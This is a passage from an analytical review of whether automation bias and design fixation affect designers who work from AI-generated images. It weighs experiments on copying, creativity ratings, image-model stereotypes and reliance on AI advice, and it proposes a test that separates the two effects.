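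The other requirements in Article 14 could do more, depending on how companies meet them. A hiring program that shows a recruiter the line in a CV that each claim is based on makes the claims easier to check. A program that offers only a score and an "override" button lets her disagree but gives her nothing to base the disagreement on. She might then accept nearly everything, or reject candidates at random to show that she is exercising oversight.

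Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but they shared a screen and could each leave the checking to the other. Requiring separate verification may prevent this. Both reviewers could still be swayed by the same machine, so a police force could show each of them several similar faces without saying which one the system had picked.

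## What happens when designers work from generated images?

The machines in the experiments so far mostly gave people answers, such as a diagnosis, an emissions figure or the exit from a maze. Designers also use AI systems called text-to-image models, such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, which produce pictures from a written description, or prompt. These models typically start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the prompt, so the same prompt gives new pictures each time, whereas an image search can only find pictures that already exist.

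### What designers do with the pictures

Designers can treat a generated picture as a design input (a starting point or requirement) at almost any stage of a project. In *When Designers Sweat*, Cavallin and Spagnol (2026) studied 16 professional designers who regularly used AI. Twelve used it early in a project, for example to develop a brief or a moodboard (a collection of pictures that sets the style). Nine used it to generate images and seven to check or refine their work. One called Midjourney "an interactive moodboard" and put the names of famous designers in prompts to steer the style.

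Generated images can also help designers talk to clients. For *Empowering Clients*, Schneider, Sinem and Stockhammer (2024) asked three architects and two students to design a house or hotel with DALL-E 3, then interviewed them. Most thought generated images could be useful at a first meeting, when the architect is still finding out what the client wants. Some expected clients to bring generated images of their own, and the architect would then have to work out whether the designs in them could be built.

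A generated picture can look like a finished proposal before anybody has worked out the design. One interviewee noted that the AI skips the sketch and goes straight to a final rendering. Another asked it to connect a barn to a house, and it only closed the barn door. Schneider and colleagues also mention realistic buildings that have no link to the street or have a load-bearing column that doesn't connect to the foundations. *When Discourse Stalls* (2025) describes generated architecture with curved landings that violated engineering constraints and balustrades attached to floors that did not exist.

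### Design fixation

Researchers worried about how pictures influence designers long before AI could generate images. Design fixation is the tendency to stick to the features of an example or earlier idea, often without noticing, and so explore fewer alternatives. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a team planning greener transport for a city. Somebody suggests electric buses, and the team spends an hour on other electric vehicles until an intern who arrived late asks about bicycles.

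David Jansson and Steven Smith published the classic experiments on fixation in 1991. They gave two groups the same design problem but showed only one group an example solution. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but the group that saw the example produced designs that were more like it. In a later experiment, designs by people who had seen an example were also less flexible and less original. Designers may even copy features of an example that don't suit the task.

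Designers may keep a feature of an example on purpose, so resemblance to the example is not always a sign of fixation. Experimenters can reduce this ambiguity by asking for as many different ideas as possible, which gives people a reason not to repeat the example.

### Sixty people and a chatbot avatar

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used this approach in May 2023 to test whether generated images help people escape fixation. They gave 60 people 20 minutes to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar. The participants had some experience of visual design, but few had worked in the industry. The brief described the chatbot as kind, loving, caring and intelligent, and included an example avatar, a robot with 14 features that the researchers planned to look for in the sketches.

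Twenty people had no further support, 20 could use Google's image search, and 20 could use Midjourney version 4. Two raters who did not know the aim of the experiment counted how many of the robot's 14 features appeared in each sketch. Each sketch's fixation score is this number divided by 14.

The researchers then estimated the effect of each kind of support with a statistical model. In the model, the chance that a typical sketch contains any one of the robot's features is

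Φ(−0.71 + b)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and b is the effect of the support. With no support, b is zero. The estimates of b are not shares of the 14 features, but the formula converts them into shares:

| Support | b | 89% interval for b | Share of features copied | Features out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 24% | 3.3 |
| Image search | 0.27 | 0.05 to 0.49 | 33% | 4.6 |
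| Midjourney | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 35% | 4.9 |

People with Midjourney copied about one and a half more features per sketch than people with no support, and the evidence for this increase is strong. People with image search copied only about a quarter of a feature less than the Midjourney group, and the intervals for the two groups mostly overlap. The experiment therefore suggests that looking at pictures increased copying, but gives little reason to think that generated pictures increased it more than ordinary ones.

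Image search seems to have reduced the number of ideas more than Midjourney did. The Midjourney group drew 92 sketches, or 4.6 each. The published estimates imply that people with no support drew between five and six each, and people with image search fewer than four. This is partly because people looking for pictures had less time to draw. When the model accounts for drawing time, there is no clear sign that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches.

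To measure variety, the raters sorted all 277 sketches into 83 groups of similar ideas and counted how many groups each person's sketches covered. Variety was probably lower with Midjourney or image search than with no support, and the estimate was slightly lower for image search. An idea's originality score was the share of other participants who did not have a similar idea. It averaged about 0.86 with no support and 0.83 with Midjourney, a difference that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call negligible. In their conclusion, they nevertheless write that Midjourney led to fewer and less varied ideas than image search did, which is the opposite of what they estimated.

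### Which picture did people copy?

The fixation score counts only features of the researchers' robot. Some are as ordinary as arms, legs and eyes, so almost any detailed character will share a few. If people who looked at pictures drew fewer but more detailed characters, their scores could rise without any copying.

The score also doesn't measure copying from the generated pictures. One participant entered the prompt "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled the Midjourney pictures. These sketches had little in common with the robot, so they would count as low in fixation. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement", because the participant escaped the original example but became fixated on the AI's pictures. Another participant said of the generated pictures, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it".

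The evidence for displacement comes from interviews and from comparing sketches with the pictures people had seen. Nobody scored displacement. The analysis covered only the Midjourney group, so people who used Google may have copied just as much from the photographs and drawings they found.

The researchers also examined the 117 prompts that participants gave Midjourney. Of these, 52 contained a word from the brief and 67 contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". Midjourney returned four pictures for each prompt, and 206 of the 468 pictures showed humanoid robots similar to the example. Many participants thus asked for something new and received another version of the example they had just seen. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) extends the idea of fixation to the models themselves and connects it to fixation in their users.

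Across the 82 sketches that people drew after entering a prompt, the number of robot features in the sketch correlated with the number in the latest set of pictures (0.56). This fits the idea that the pictures caused the copying, but somebody who had already decided to draw a robot would probably ask Midjourney for robots too, which would produce the same correlation.

This is an early result about people who were new to the tool, and the researchers describe it as showing "somewhat naïve use". Midjourney version 4 also took time to produce each set of pictures, which left less of the 20 minutes for drawing.

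### More creative, but no more useful

In other experiments, judges have rated designers' work as more creative when it was made with generated images. Fu, Bin and colleagues (2024), in *Creativity in the Age of AI*, had 36 designers make social media adverts for a research group's new website. Each designer worked for 25 minutes with DALL-E 2, through ChatGPT, and for 25 minutes without AI. Half started with the AI. Five members of the research group then rated 105 adverts without knowing which had involved AI.

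On seven-point scales, the adverts made with AI scored higher for creativity (3.91 against 3.46) and for being "weird" (4.26 against 3.46). The judges' ratings did not differ significantly on how well the adverts would perform, how attractive they were or how well they represented the group. The judges liked the bright colours of the adverts made with AI, but complained that some were too busy or had text they couldn't read.

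These results don't necessarily contradict the avatar experiment, because the two teams measured originality differently. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues measured how many other participants had the same idea, while Fu and colleagues asked people to judge each advert. Suppose 20 designers ask the same model for a friendly robot in bright colours. Each advert might look creative beside a plain one made without AI, even though the 20 look similar.

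The effect on originality was smaller in a landscape architecture course. In *Prompting Design*, Huff, George and Fernberg (2026) had 35 students design two residential gardens, one with traditional methods and one with the help of Midjourney. Three licensed landscape architects rated the 70 designs on five-point scales. Originality averaged 2.67 with AI and 2.51 without it. The researchers count this as a significant improvement (p = 0.044), but they tested for a difference in only one direction. A test in both directions would give about 0.09, and their 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

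The researchers had expected the gardens made with AI to be less functional, because an image generator has no information about the site. But functionality did not clearly differ, averaging 2.82 with AI and 2.87 without it. The landscape architects were right only 49% of the time when asked to pick out the AI-assisted designs.

Students who said that AI had helped them explore more new ideas scored lower on functionality (a correlation of −0.42) and balance (−0.46). Huff and colleagues suggest that some students may have been so taken with the images that they stopped thinking critically about their designs. It is also possible that weaker students found the images more helpful. The researchers compared seven survey questions with seven scores, giving 49 possible correlations, so one or two could appear by chance. They also report that the heaviest use of AI was associated with lower scores,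 but they had no record of how much each student used it.

### A score for copying from the AI

In *The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type*, Ge and Hou (2025) came closer to measuring fixation displacement. They asked 84 environmental design students how to exhibit a single terracotta warrior and horse abroad so that visitors would sense a vast army. Half of the students used ChatGPT-4o to generate images from their descriptions, and half used Midjourney to generate images from existing ones. In each half, some students received photographs of the warriors as references and others received abstract paintings based on the photographs.

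Eight experts scored the first round of ideas from 1 to 7. For "repetition", they compared each student's sketches with the AI images the student had used, and gave a higher score for more copying:

| Average score | ChatGPT-4o | Midjourney | Abstract paintings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.69 | 2.81 | 3.60 | 2.89 |
| Number of ideas | 3.92 | 2.74 | 3.61 | 3.05 |
| Practicality | 4.20 | 3.00 | 3.85 | 3.34 |
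| Repetition of AI images | 3.84 | 3.00 | 3.72 | 3.10 |

The groups with more original ideas also copied more from the generated images. This can happen if the images were better than what the students would have thought of, or at least looked new to the experts. If so, a high copying score doesn't always mean a worse design, although copying may be bad for a student who is learning to come up with ideas.

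Ge and Hou conclude that AI tools enhance creativity, but every student in their experiment used AI, so the results can only show that some combinations of tools and references worked better than others. It is also unclear why the ChatGPT group did better, because ChatGPT-4o and Midjourney differ in many ways besides what the user has to put in.

### Generated images or other people's buildings?

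Designers usually have sources other than generated images to work from. Architects, for instance, often study existing buildings before they design a new one. *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared generated images with existing buildings as sources. Thirty-six students, many without architectural training, first sketched a concept for a laboratory building on their own. Half of them then revised it with DALL-E 3, and the other half with ArchDaily, a website that shows real architectural projects.

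Eight judges rated the designs, and the students who used AI and those who used ArchDaily did not differ significantly in how much they improved overall. The groups did not differ significantly in mental workload or confidence in the task either. But the AI group lost some of their general belief in their own creativity compared with the ArchDaily group. Novices seemed to make better revisions with AI, though Xiao and colleagues warn against relying on this result because the subgroups were small and the judges' ratings were not very consistent.

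Like the avatar experiment, this one gives little evidence that generated images have a very different effect from ordinary ones. It can't show whether either kind of image helped, because no group revised its designs without images.

*Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (2026) found some differences between stages of the work. While participants were looking for ideas, they felt less mental demand with AI support than with another designer, and their ideas tended to score higher for novelty. When they developed an idea, AI seemed to help with novelty and detail, while a curated set of pictures helped them reach a design that solved the problem.

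Cavallin and Spagnol report a sharper trade-off among 16 professional designers, who had an hour to design a hand-held blender. Ten used AI to generate images and to think through the problem, and five used it only to think through the problem. On five-point scales, those who generated images scored 1.1 points higher for looks and 0.5 points higher for originality, but 0.7 points lower for meeting the requirements.

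The last figure must be a mistake, because 13 of the 16 designers got full marks for meeting the requirements, and the scores given for the other three allow a gap of at most 0.2 points. The remaining differences are hard to interpret because the designers chose how to use AI. Those who were already good at making attractive pictures may have been keener to generate them.

### Would rougher pictures help?

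Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suspected that the detail and finish of Midjourney's pictures, which designers call fidelity, made people more likely to copy them. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found less fixation when designers saw partial photographs.

Designers have traditionally worked at low fidelity early in a project, when they want to explore many ideas, and at high fidelity later, when they refine one. A rough sketch keeps people focused on the main idea, whereas a detailed picture encourages them to argue over minor points. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) points out that this practice developed when high fidelity was expensive to produce. With AI, a designer can have a polished picture before making any rough sketches.

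Seven professional designers at a large car company told Lin, Kittur and colleagues (*Inkspire*, 2025) that generated designs were "too complete" to build on. They often felt that they could only use a design as it was or throw it away. In response, the researchers built a tool, also called Inkspire, that turns generated pictures back into sketches.

When a designer draws a line in Inkspire, the tool generates an image of a product that fits it. The tool then reduces the image to an outline, keeping the edges between the product's main parts and discarding lines that come only from surface texture. This outline appears under the designer's drawing. The designer adds another line, and the process repeats. Inkspire also suggests objects that could stand for an abstract idea, such as a tortoise for a "protective" car.

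Six professional designers and six novices used Inkspire and a more ordinary tool, in which they drew a sketch, typed a prompt and asked for a picture. They designed a lamp on the theme of serenity and a chair on the theme of fluidity. On seven-point scales, they rated Inkspire higher for exploration (5.8 against 3.8) and inspiration (5.9 against 4.0). Their prompts also varied more with Inkspire. One participant using the ordinary tool began with "serenity lamp" and kept adding details such as clear glass and a black base. With Inkspire, the same person tried silk, a river and a waterfall as ideas for the chair.

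These results don't show that rougher pictures reduce fixation. Lin and colleagues relied on ratings and records of what people did, and didn't count copied features. Inkspire itself supplied many of the more varied prompts. It also differed from the ordinary tool in several ways, including the outlines, the suggested objects and the new picture after every stroke. Participants could still see the polished pictures beside their drawing.

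*Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026), a smaller study, also leaves the question open. Nine design students created mascots with an AI tool that took typed prompts, sketches, or sketches with a few descriptive words. When students sketched, a hidden prompt told the model to make rough pictures resembling coloured-pencil drawings. Students tended to produce more ideas with sketches alone than with typed prompts, but the results for variety, originality and quality were inconclusive.

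The hidden prompt applied only when students sketched, so any benefit could come from the rougher pictures or from the sketching itself. The students strongly preferred typing, even though sketching may have given them more ideas. A company that asked its customers which they preferred would probably choose typing.

### When the picture is wrong

The studies described here measured copying, the number and variety of ideas, judges' ratings, or the designers' own opinions. None measured how often designers accept a generated picture that is wrong. Whether any of the findings count as automation bias is a separate question.

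The closest evidence is the functionality scores from the landscape course, which suggest that students who used Midjourney did not design clearly less workable gardens. However, the researchers had encouraged them to treat the images as inspiration, not as finished designs. It is also unclear from the scores whether students noticed and corrected the errors in the images or never used the parts that were wrong.

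Some errors reached the finished adverts in the experiment by Fu and colleagues. One judge noticed a strange artefact next to the word "innovation". Another was disturbed by what looked like an adult with a hand on a child. The designers could have used other software to fix at least some of these problems. They may not have noticed them, or they may have run out of time, since they had only 25 minutes.

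The professionals who designed blenders rejected many of the pictures they generated. Several rewrote their prompts repeatedly, and one used Photoshop to repair badly drawn hands. Designers who went through four or more of these rounds averaged a score of 3.1 for their final design, while those with one or none averaged at least 4.0. These designers did not accept whatever the AI gave them, but they were reacting to faults they could see. It would be harder to notice that a blender with a well-drawn handle had no room for a motor.

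In an interview, one of the highest-scoring designers admitted relying heavily on the AI's output and added, "I don't question the information that actually arrives". This is a single remark, and Cavallin and Spagnol did not check whether any of the information was wrong.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) report a much larger experiment, with planted errors in generated diagrams. They tested whether 577 people would keep using an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the AI less after seeing more errors. Errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones, although a machine that fails at something easy might seem less trustworthy. Because continued use depends on the errors people notice, the experiment does not show how many wrong diagrams they would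 have accepted without noticing.

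## Does automation bias carry over to generated images used as design inputs?

Nobody seems to have counted the faulty features that designers carry over from generated images into finished designs, or shown that they keep them because a machine produced them. The case for expecting automation bias among designers is therefore an argument from experiments with other decision aids:

1. When an automated aid is usually good and checking it takes effort, people often use its output in place of their own search for information.
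2. A generated image that a designer takes as a design input is an aid of this kind.
3. The image does not show which of its features follow from the brief and which the model filled in to complete the picture.
4. Designers will therefore keep some features that are wrong and overlook some needs that the image does not show.

### A ramp that is too steep

Suppose an architect asks a text-to-image model for a welcoming clinic entrance with steps and a wheelchair ramp, then starts her drawings from a result she likes. On the real site, the door is 0.6 m above the pavement. When she fits the picture to the site, the ramp is 3 m long, which gives it a slope of 1 in 5. If the rules allow a slope of no more than 1 in 12, the ramp has to be 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 m long.

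If she keeps the 3 m ramp, she makes a commission error. She has followed the image even though it contradicts the site dimensions and the rule, both of which she could have looked up.

The picture also has no level landing at the top, where someone in a wheelchair could stop to open the door without rolling backwards. If she never considers a landing because the picture doesn't have one, she makes an omission error. With a 1.5 m landing, the ramp and landing would take up 8.7 m, almost three times the length in the picture, and she might have to redesign the whole entrance.

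As with the prescribing software, either mistake counts as automation bias only if she would not have made it unaided.

The slope takes one division to calculate, but she first has to draw the ramp on the site plan, because the picture has no dimensions and its perspective hides the slope. She also has to think of checking the ramp. A doctor who gets a suggested diagnosis has one thing to verify, whereas this picture also includes a door width, a handrail height, a step depth and a place for rainwater to go. If a picture that took seconds to make has 30 such features and each takes five minutes to check, a full check takes two and a half hours.

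### Is a picture a decision aid?

The comparison with decision aids has some support. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, note that decision support and generative AI both tend to offer people a complete solution, which they can accept, reject or edit. Their position paper, which draws on their own work on AI-assisted decisions, shows that the two kinds of tool have a similar format, but not that people respond to them in the same way.

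A diagnostic program's output is an explicit claim, such as that a patient has pneumonia, while a picture of a ramp includes no claim that the ramp is legal. This difference may matter less than it seems. The map display on the Royal Majesty did not indicate that the GPS was working either, but the officers inferred it from a ship's symbol in the right place. Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias covers any cue that people use in this way.

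It is less clear that a generated image is "usually good" in the way a reliable GPS is. A model can be excellent at light and materials but poor at slopes, so no single figure describes how often its pictures are right. Designers who know this have a reason to ignore the picture's dimensions from the start. Many do seem wary. In a survey by the design software company Figma, 78% of respondents said AI made them more efficient, but only 32% said they could rely on its output (cited in Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew, *The Centaur and the Minotaur*, a 2026 discussion paper for the UK's Design Council). However, Skitka's students also thought their aid was less reliable than it was, and they still made errors by following it.

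Professional designers may also defer less than the participants in many experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that five of the studies that found automation bias gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four others with experts and suitable tasks found none.

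An architect working on her own project has more in common with these experts than with the online workers. But the breast-screening readers in Taib's study were also experts doing a familiar task, and they missed far more cancers when the AI failed to mark them. Expertise is a reason to expect a smaller effect among designers, and perhaps one that differs between features that are present and features that are missing.

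### Details that nobody asked for

The architect's prompt mentioned a ramp but didn't specify its slope, who was walking through the door, or what they were wearing, so the model had to fill in those details. Audits of image models have found that such unrequested details follow patterns.

In *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), Choi, Lee and colleagues tested five models with eight everyday objects, including cars, laptops, sofas and toasters. For each object, they used one plain prompt and nine that named a group of people, such as "car for women". They generated 20 images per prompt with each model, or 8,000 in all. Another AI model recorded features such as colour and shape, and a human check of 1,040 of these records confirmed 92% of them.

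The researchers scored how far the images for each group differed from those for the plain prompt, where 0 means the same mix of features and 1 means no overlap:

| Group named in the prompt | Average difference from the plain prompt |
|---|---|
| Middle-aged people | 0.222 |
| White people | 0.234 |
| Men | 0.266 |
| Women | 0.295 |
| Elderly people | 0.302 |

A designer who asks for a toaster without specifying a user therefore tends to get an image closer to those the models generate for middle-aged or White people than to those they generate for elderly people. The gaps between groups are modest. The audit recorded only how things looked, and the "elderly" version is itself a stereotype, so the results don't show that an elderly person would find the plain toaster harder to use.

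Other patterns were much stronger. Cars for men were mostly sedans, while cars for women were compacts or hatchbacks. In 26.6% of the combinations of model, object and group, all 20 images shared some feature, such as the rose gold colour of laptops for women. A designer who picks the best of 20 such images has no choice about that feature, although the process may feel like a wide search.

Rewording the prompt only partly solves the problem. When the researchers used prompts meant to reduce bias, the images for different groups became more alike, but so did the images within each group, because the models had replaced one stereotype with another default.

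The paper summarises audits of generated pictures of people, which found that prompts for high-status jobs tend to produce white men and prompts for caring jobs tend to produce women. Even the prompt "a person" tends to produce a light-skinned Western man. Such pictures could lead to omission errors. If everyone in a picture of the clinic's entrance is young and walking unaided, the architect may not think of a patient with a walking frame. This is plausible, but the audits examined only the pictures and did not test how designers used them.

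### The designer chose the picture

A designer writes the prompt, looks through the results and discards most of them, whereas a nurse does not choose which alerts appear on her screen. One could argue that the designer has therefore already exercised her own judgement by the time she settles on an image. Ramalingam and colleagues report that Zaha Hadid Architects takes only 10% to 15% of its AI output forward to 3D modelling.

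Such a high rejection rate shows that the firm's architects don't accept whatever the model gives them, but not why they reject images. If an architect generates 100 entrances that all have a steep ramp and keeps the ten with the best composition, those ten will still have steep ramps. Selection removes only the faults she looks for, or those that happen to appear alongside something else she dislikes.

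Design work may even favour some faults in generated images. In *FocusGen*, Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied 16 creative professionals using a tool that simulates audience members. Each simulated person has an age, an occupation and a life story, and generates pictures to suit their supposed tastes. Two of the designers were working on a mascot for a beauty fair. When they changed the gender of the simulated audience, robots appeared among the mascots for the first time.

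The designers were delighted and took up the idea. The researchers suspect that the link between gender and robots came from a stereotype in the underlying model. In an earlier version of the paper, they had presented the designer's selection as the main safeguard against stereotypes, but they concluded that it "operated here in the opposite direction". The designers wanted something surprising, and a stereotype could satisfy them if they did not recognise it as a stereotype.

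This is the researchers' interpretation of one episode. They did not test whether the robots came from a stereotype or from chance, or whether the designers would have rejected the robots if they had known about the link. The episode still casts doubt on the idea that choosing among images protects a designer from details the model has filled in.

Another participant in the study described the tool as a way to "understand how people think without directly conducting user research". This is closer to automation bias, because the automated output would replace a search for information. The simulated people were a poor substitute for real ones. In a separate test with 27 real participants, the tool ranked images on each person's behalf, and its rankings correlated only weakly (0.26) with the person's own. The paper doesn't say whether the designer who made the remark skipped any research because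 of the tool.

### "It's only a concept image"

Designers also know that an early picture is provisional. The architect expects to replace it with measured drawings, which an official may check against the building rules before construction. The landscape students were meant to treat Midjourney's images as inspiration, and their gardens were not clearly less workable.

If later checks catch the steep ramp, it will hurt nobody, but it could still waste a lot of time. By the time someone calculates that the ramp needs 7.2 m, the client may have approved the entrance and the engineer may have put a gas meter where the ramp has to go. Later checks are also better at catching commission errors than omission errors. An official can compare a ramp with a rule, but there may be no rule requiring a bench for patients waiting for a lift home.

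Designers may also soon stop treating a generated image as provisional. *Fixation by Design*, an essay by Humbi Song, who taught a course on AI at Harvard's Graduate School of Design, describes a typical student who arrives with a rough but promising idea for a space and generates an image. Forty minutes later, the student is refining a Midjourney picture and has often forgotten the best parts of the original idea. Students told Song that they had let the tool steer. These are a teacher's observations, without a count or a comparison group, so a student who started from a magazine photograph might have drifted in the same way.

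### When there is no right answer

Song points out that designers mostly choose between better and worse options for a particular site and brief, which makes failures harder to detect. For example, a ramp can break a rule, but the choice between brick and timber usually can't be right or wrong.

In design, the term "automation bias" therefore fits only where a measurement, a rule or a user's need could contradict the image. An architect who copies the colour of a door from a generated image has made no error, even if she gave it little thought. If every architect in the city copies the same colour, the result may be dull, but that isn't automation bias.

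Images and advice could still have their greatest influence on choices of this kind, because nothing reveals a poor choice. *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) offers some evidence. In this experiment, 90 people, mostly engineering students, chose the better of two jet engine brackets, 30 times each. Participants could rotate the brackets on screen, see how each one bent under load and compare their figures on a graph. They also saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an optimisation model.

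The researchers controlled the suggestions. The published percentages imply that 15 of the 30 suggestions were right and six were wrong. In the other nine pairs, neither bracket was better overall, and the researchers chose one to suggest at random. In the first experiment, participants had to balance weight against strength. In the second, they also had to consider manufacturing time, and half of them saw an example meant to explain the suggestion. These are the median shares of suggestions that people followed:

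| Suggestion | Two goals | Three goals | Three goals, with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Neither bracket better | 78% | 45% | 44% |

When one bracket was better, the engineers mostly resisted wrong advice, and in the first experiment they were more likely to reject a correct suggestion than to follow an incorrect one. This is closer to under-reliance than to automation bias. They had the relevant figures in front of them, so checking the advice took little effort.

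With two goals and no better bracket, participants followed the arbitrary suggestion 78% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests that advice can sway people when neither option is better. But the effect disappeared with three goals, even though a harder comparison should make people rely on advice more. The two experiments also used different brackets and took place more than two years apart. Everyone seems to have seen the same bracket suggested in each pair, so participants in the first experiment may have preferred those brackets anyway. A comparison group that saw no suggestions would have shown whether they did.

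### AI advice to engineers

Other experiments with engineering designers show that AI advice affects their work, but give little evidence of how often designers follow wrong advice. Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed data from 100 mechanical engineering students improving trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. For each truss, a student chose a change meant to increase its strength relative to its weight, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The student gained five points for a good change and lost five for a bad one.

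The analysis covers the first 20 problems, in which the AI was right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% of the time for the rest. Without help, the students scored about −35 on average on a scale from −100 to 100, meaning they chose a good change in only about a third of the problems. Following the better AI was therefore sensible, and even the worse one was not much less accurate than the students themselves.

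With the worse AI, students who relied on it more tended to have less confidence in themselves, and students who were better at the task reached higher final scores (a correlation of 0.33). Neither link was clear with the better AI. This fits the idea that skill matters most when a designer has to recognise bad advice. Chong and colleagues report correlations, not how many bad suggestions students accepted, so we can't calculate a rate of automation bias from the paper.

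Carnegie Mellon University's project summary *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* adds that the students' confidence in the AI changed when it did badly but not when it did well, and that they often drew the wrong lessons from feedback. Another of the university's summaries, *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, reports that people often blamed themselves for the AI's poor performance, which could lead them to keep relying on it. The students learned after every problem whether their choice had been good, but an architect working from a generated picture of a ramp gets no such feedback and may not hear about a mistake for months.

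Experiments with whole teams have given mixed results. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (2021), Zhang, Raina and colleagues abruptly changed the design problem partway through the experiment. Before the change, AI improved the early results of low-performing teams but hurt high-performing teams throughout. According to the university's summary of this work, the harm came from mental overload and misplaced confidence. But in *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), teams with AI performed better, coped better with disruption and explored a wider range of solutions.

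Good teams can do worse with AI even if they don't defer to it, for instance because reading its suggestions takes time. To attribute this to automation bias, researchers would have to show that the teams did worse because they accepted bad suggestions.

### Pictures that outweigh numbers

The advice in these experiments concerned brackets and trusses, whose performance can be measured. An experiment with drones is closer to the architect's situation because it tested how designers choose when they see a picture alongside better evidence. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, showed 156 students drones designed by an AI system and asked them to choose the best one for a task such as monitoring wildfires. For each task, the students made one choice using 3D pictures of the drones, another using performance figures, and another using both.

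In the simplest task, they chose between two drones. The better performer looked odd, and the other looked conventional. The published statistics imply these results:

| What the students saw | Chose the better drone |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 11% |
| Figures only | 97% |
| Picture and figures | 65% |

With the picture alone, students chose the better drone less than half of the time, which is worse than chance. When they also had the numbers, about a third chose the drone that performed worse. Adding the picture also reduced accuracy when there were eight drones to choose from. With 16 drones, it reduced accuracy among the 127 engineering students, but not clearly among the 29 drone hobbyists.

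Some of the students who switched may have had good reasons. The researchers had told students to use their own engineering knowledge as well as the simulator's results, and a simulator can leave things out. One student wrote of the drone with the best figures, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". This student was wrong by the researchers' measure, but nobody built the drones to test them.

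At the clinic entrance, a ramp that looks normal could carry more weight than a dimension on the site plan, just as a normal-looking drone carried more weight with the students than a table of figures. But this would not in itself be automation bias. An AI had designed every drone and a computer had produced the figures, so the students were not choosing between a machine and their own judgement. A human engineer's drawing might have influenced them just as much.

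### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Ramalingam and colleagues are much more certain that the bias carries over. They write that automation bias is causing all areas of design to drift towards letting AI lead. Their main evidence is the 2024 Midjourney experiment. It found nearly as much copying with image search as with Midjourney, so it can't show that designers deferred to a machine.

They also misdescribe *Engaging with AI* as an interface design experiment with designers as participants. It tested 108 people who were choosing meals for someone with diabetes. After wrong advice, people abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right on their own (46%). This is more evidence that people defer to recommendations when a question has a right answer, but it doesn't show whether designers defer to generated images.

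The paper opens with scenes that its authors say come from real situations. In one, a junior architect thinks a building should respond to how people use the square outside. Her team has already made a shortlist from 200 AI-generated façades, and the review is tomorrow. To raise her point, she would have to undo work everyone else considers finished.

The scene suggests that rejecting advice can be harder in a studio than in most experiments. A participant alone at a screen can do it with a click, while the junior architect has to persuade her colleagues and delay a deadline. That could make deference more common in a studio than in a laboratory. But the paper doesn't report how often such scenes happen, or how often the architect gets her way. A shortlist of façades by a famous human architect might be even harder to challenge.

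### An experiment that would decide

Even a large study that found steep ramps in designs based on generated images would not show that automation bias was the cause, because any picture can cause fixation. Song recounts research by Jansson and Smith in which student engineers saw a person's design for a spill-proof coffee cup. The researchers pointed out its flaws, but the flaws kept reappearing in the students' own sketches.

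An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving three groups of designers the same brief for a clinic entrance, with a site plan and the access rules. One group would get no image. The other two would get the same picture, with the steep ramp, the missing landing and several other flaws. The experimenter would tell one of these groups that an AI had generated it from the brief, and the other that a person had drawn it from the brief. Because the pictures are identical, any difference between these two groups must come from what the designers believe about the source.

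The experimenter would then count the flaws that each designer carried over, the needs that each one missed, and the checks that each one made, such as opening the access rules or measuring the ramp. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Drew a ramp that was too steep | Opened the access rules |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 10% | 70% |
| Image, "drawn by a person" | 35% | 50% |
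| Image, "generated by an AI" | 45% | 35% |

Here the picture adds 25 percentage points to the share of steep ramps, through fixation or ordinary trust in a colleague. The AI label adds another 10 points, which fixation can't explain. The fall in checking from 50% to 35% would support automation bias as the reason for those 10 points, since designers would be using the machine's output in place of the rules.

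Other fields offer precedents for both halves of the test. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) gave more than 1,100 online workers equivalent suggestions from an AI or from other people. When participants heeded a suggestion, they used it in much the same way whether it came from an AI or a person. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of scientific writing, measured how much people edited a text instead of asking how much they trusted it. In design, counting flaws and checks would similarly measure what people do.

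The label could also have the opposite effect. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred identical texts when they were labeled as human-written. If designers are similarly biased against AI images, they might check them more carefully and copy fewer flaws.

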